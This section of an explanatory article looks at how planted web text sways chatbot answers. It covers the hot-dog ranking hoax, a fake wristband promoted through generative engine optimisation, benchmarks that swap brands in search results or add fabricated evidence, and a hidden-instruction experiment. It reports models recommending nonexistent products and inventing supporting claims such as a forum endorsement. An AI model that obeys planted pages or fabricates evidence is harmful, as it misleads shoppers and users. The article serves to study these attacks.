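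In later training, similarity to the questions users ask may matter more than rewarding truth. Waight and colleagues, for example, found that instruction data weakened the slant in the model's Chinese answers more when the data was in Chinese.

Training a model to be truthful could still have helped with Graf and colleagues' question about vaccine side effects, but not with planted praise of a Citroen's comfort.

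## What do manipulated rankings on the live web show?

In the experiments described so far, models were trained on planted text, which changed their weights. Most public stories about "poisoned" chatbots seem to involve a chatbot that finds a planted page while searching the web for an answer. News reports often call both data poisoning. Many of these stories are about rankings and recommendations, so they are easy to mistake for evidence that training on a little text changes a model's opinions.

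### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that he had made up. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating his ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

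In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quoted Germain's BBC report as proof that anyone with a website can poison training data. Training data is very unlikely to be the cause, because the chatbots picked up Germain's page so quickly. Developers collect pretraining text in advance and then train a large model for weeks or months, so a page published yesterday can't have affected the weights of a chatbot people are using today. A search engine can find a new page within hours.

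A comment under Schneier's post also suggests retrieval. Less than four hours after the post appeared, an anonymous reader pasted in an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that described Germain's article as deliberately fake and mentioned Schneier's post. Grok could only have found that post by searching. Germain could also change the answers by editing his page. Some chatbots had flagged the ranking as a possible joke, but they seemed to treat it more seriously for a while after he added "this is not satire".

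The question asked for a ranking, but it also fell in a data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on the topic. Germain's own site gets little traffic, as he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, but that didn't matter because no other page ranked journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. Chatbots might have repeated an invented fact just as readily if nobody else had written about it, such as the name of the championship's winner. To find out whether the ranking or the void mattered, Germain would also have had to plant an obscure fact and a ranking of something popular, such as laptops.

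### A wristband that doesn't exist

A Chinese case from the following month came closer to a ranking with real competition. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV's annual consumer-rights programme exposed abuses of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting products into chatbots' answers. The most detailed account is *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞* by 陈 (2026), a reporter for the newspaper *21st Century Business Herald*.

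For the programme, someone from the industry bought GEO software on a shopping site and invented a smart wristband called Apollo-9. The software wrote more than ten articles praising the wristband, with fake reviews and ratings, and posted two of them. Two hours later, when asked about the Apollo-9, a chatbot repeated the articles' nonsense claims, which The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) translates as "quantum-entanglement sensors" and "black hole-level battery life".

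That question named the product, so the planted articles were the only text about it. The insider then posted 11 more articles over three days, including eight "expert reviews" and two industry rankings, and asked for recommendations for a health wristband without naming one. Two chatbots put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists. This is stronger evidence that planted text can change a ranking, because the chatbots had plenty of real wristbands to recommend. But a television programme shows the attempts that worked, and even unpoisoned lists change from one run to the next, so the demonstration can't show how often shoppers would see the fake wristband.

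Accounts of the case disagree about what the articles poisoned. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026) says that marketing firms poison training data. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, China Daily, 2026) instead describes an attempt to manipulate what AI retrieves when answering. The Chinese-language newspaper report *315晚會打假／AI大模型遭「投毒」 付費洗腦成灰色產業鏈* (世界新聞網) likewise says that the method contaminates the outside sources a model reads, not the model itself. The two-hour delay supports the retrieval account.

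One leading GEO provider told 陈 that it could also bury complaints about a client, such as reports of slow service, under large amounts of positive text. With the client's authorisation, it could get the original posts taken down by reporting them to the platform. Waight and colleagues described a government doing both to the news, but any company can pay a GEO firm to do them.

### Swapping brands in search results

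In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) built a test called FORGE to measure how often this works. They chose 225 kinds of product and service in 15 categories, ran a web search in Chinese for each, and saved the first ten usable pages. In the top three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one and changed nothing else. They then gave all ten pages to a model and asked for five recommendations. The model counts as fooled if the invented brand appears in its answer.

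Luo and Chen tested 12 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The models recommended the invented brand in 42.7% of answers on average, ranging from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the most susceptible model. When a model recommended the invented brand, it ranked it first 57% of the time. With the original pages, none of 275 answers included an invented brand.

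Some categories were much easier to manipulate than others. The models recommended an invented restaurant or café in 81.7% of answers, but an invented brand of phone or computer in 22.8%. To see why, Luo and Chen asked six of the models to recommend brands without giving them any web pages. In categories where the six mostly named the same brands, models tended to recommend the invented ones less often (a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories). Luo and Chen conclude that models resist manipulation when they have stable knowledge of a market from training.

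This fits the idea that a weak prior makes an answer easy to change, but the web pages also differed between categories. The ten pages about a phone or computer product featured 6.8 different brands on average, against 9.1 for restaurants and cafés. So a fake phone brand on three pages competed with real brands that appeared on several of the other seven, while a fake restaurant often faced rivals that appeared only once. The test can't separate the effect of a strong prior from that of strong competition on the pages.

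Luo and Chen found that adding a paragraph about the fake to a page and leaving the real brands in place worked less well than replacing the brand name throughout, which suggests that competition from the real brands weakens the effect. Replacing the whole page with a fake review worked best on 11 of the 12 models.

A page's position mattered even more. A single doctored page at the top of the results fooled the two most vulnerable of six openly available models 27% of the time, but in any lower position it fooled the models only 1% to 4% of the time. These figures cover only electronics, where the models were fooled least often, so one page might fool them more often in a search for restaurants. Luo and Chen didn't test how hard it is to reach the top, but in 52.4% of their searches the first result was on a site where anyone can post.

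Telling the models to be careful with unfamiliar brands and look for agreement between sources raised the share of fooled answers by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 24 points in the six commercial models. One possible reason is that three doctored pages agree with each other. Discarding any brand that the model named only when given the pages eliminated 95% of the fakes, but also about two-thirds of the genuine recommendations.

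FORGE tests recommendations, but the fooled models gave answers that were false as well as biased. The products didn't exist, and the models invented evidence for them. Claude Opus 4.7 described a fictional screen protector as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities" (V2EX is a Chinese forum), a claim that appeared on none of the doctored pages. A shopper could check that claim, or whether the Apollo-9 has quantum-entanglement sensors. These cases therefore don't show that chatbots are easier to fool about opinions than about facts.

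### False facts with invented evidence

Factual answers also change when a model reads misleading text. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims, some obviously wrong and others subtly distorted. GPT-4.1 also wrote evidence for each claim, such as expert statements. It drafted the evidence, flagged anything that conflicted with well-known facts, and rewrote the evidence to remove the conflicts, each in a separate role. The researchers then asked seven models to rate each claim's credibility from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

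These are GPT-5's average scores:

| Kind of false claim | No evidence | First draft of the evidence | Evidence after three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious falsehood | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.86 |
| True context with false details | 1.70 | 1.61 | 3.65 |
| Subtle distortion | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |

The first drafts barely changed the scores, and lowered them on the less obvious claims. After the rewrites, scores rose by 1.67 to 1.97 points. Scores for the obvious falsehoods rose nearly as much as the others but started lower, so they stayed below the midpoint of 3, while the other two groups crossed it. This fits the earlier argument about margins.

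The rewritten evidence raised scores by 93.0% on average across the models. A single piece raised GPT-5's score by 85.4%. That would raise a starting score of 1.94 to about 3.6, from clear disbelief to mild belief.

So a small amount of text supplied at answer time can also sway models on checkable facts. But the evidence was written to avoid contradicting anything well known, which removed much of the protection that related facts might have given. The claims also came from news stories, and a model may have known little about many of them. The models rated each claim's credibility after seeing only evidence in its favour, which might lead even a careful person to give a higher score. Still, adding the evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions across 800 requests for ordinary advice, such as whether to get vaccinated.

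As in Slocum and colleagues' training experiment, reasoning at length didn't protect the models. Luo and Chen found that two small models were fooled 9 and 18 points more often with reasoning turned on, and Wan and colleagues found that Qwen-turbo scored false claims 23.1% higher when it reasoned first.

### An instruction that backfired

Planted text can also hurt the product it promotes. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked them to rank the products. Four of the documents were about earbuds from Edifier, a lesser-known brand. Paeng changed one of these four, in some trials by hiding an instruction to recommend the product, and counted how often the Edifier earbuds ranked first or second. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with 50 trials per condition.

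| Change to one of the four Edifier documents | Edifier in the top two |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Replaced with a review of another brand | 28% |
| Hidden instruction added | 8% |
| Hidden instruction added, with text three times as long and exaggerated praise | 0% |

Adding the instruction to the document hurt Edifier more than removing the document would have, even though the other three documents were unchanged. Paeng hypothesises that the model recognises the instruction as manipulation and marks down the whole brand. When he made Opus check each document for hidden instructions, it found the planted one every time, and in 96% of trials its answer included a promise to judge the products on their merits. It still put Edifier in the top two only 4% of the time.

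The instruction alone had different effects in other models, raising Edifier's rate from 17% to 40% in GPT-4o mini and hardly changing it in Claude Haiku 4.5. The study covers one kind of product, and the fall was smaller for two better-known brands. Still, the results show that a company could damage a rival by hiding clumsy instructions in a page about the rival's products.

The reaction seems to occur only when there is an obvious instruction. Exaggerated praise without an instruction raised Edifier's rate in Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 26% to 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the fakes in 47.6% of Luo and Chen's tests, where the doctored pages contained no instructions. There is also little reason to expect the same reaction in training, since warnings didn't stop Slocum and colleagues' model from learning the more plausible claims.

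### From search results to training data

Open rankings and data voids should be easy targets in both settings, whether the question asks for an opinion or an obscure fact. FORGE's contrast between restaurants and phones is the best evidence about open rankings in retrieval.

The number of planted pages needed to sway a chatbot's search results doesn't carry over to training, because a search engine chooses only a few pages for the model to read. Three planted pages out of ten make up 30% of that reading, however much people have written about the subject. If a model's training data contained 300 texts recommending real wristbands, a poisoner would need about 129 planted texts to reach the same share, or about 12,900 if there were 30,000 real texts. A few articles that can manipulate a chatbot's search results might therefore have no noticeable effect in training.

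Germain's page worked within a day, whereas a page planted for training has no effect until a developer collects it and finishes training a new model on it. Deleting the page after that doesn't remove its effect on the model. A retrieved page stops affecting answers when it disappears from the search results or when better pages outrank it, as news coverage of Germain's hoax apparently did for Grok.

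A chatbot that searches can also show its sources, so a user can see that a ranking comes from the winner's own website. Developers can block that page. 寻空 (2026) reports in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that DeepSeek opened its search tool to outside developers in October and promised to filter out GEO manipulation, but cautions that the filter may not catch everything. When a recommendation comes from the model's weights, users have no link to check and developers have no single page to block.

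Pages planted for search engines can end up in training data later if a developer's crawler collects them before anyone takes them down. By then, Germain's article will probably be outnumbered by reports that it was a hoax. There would be no such reports to counter a GEO campaign that nobody exposed.
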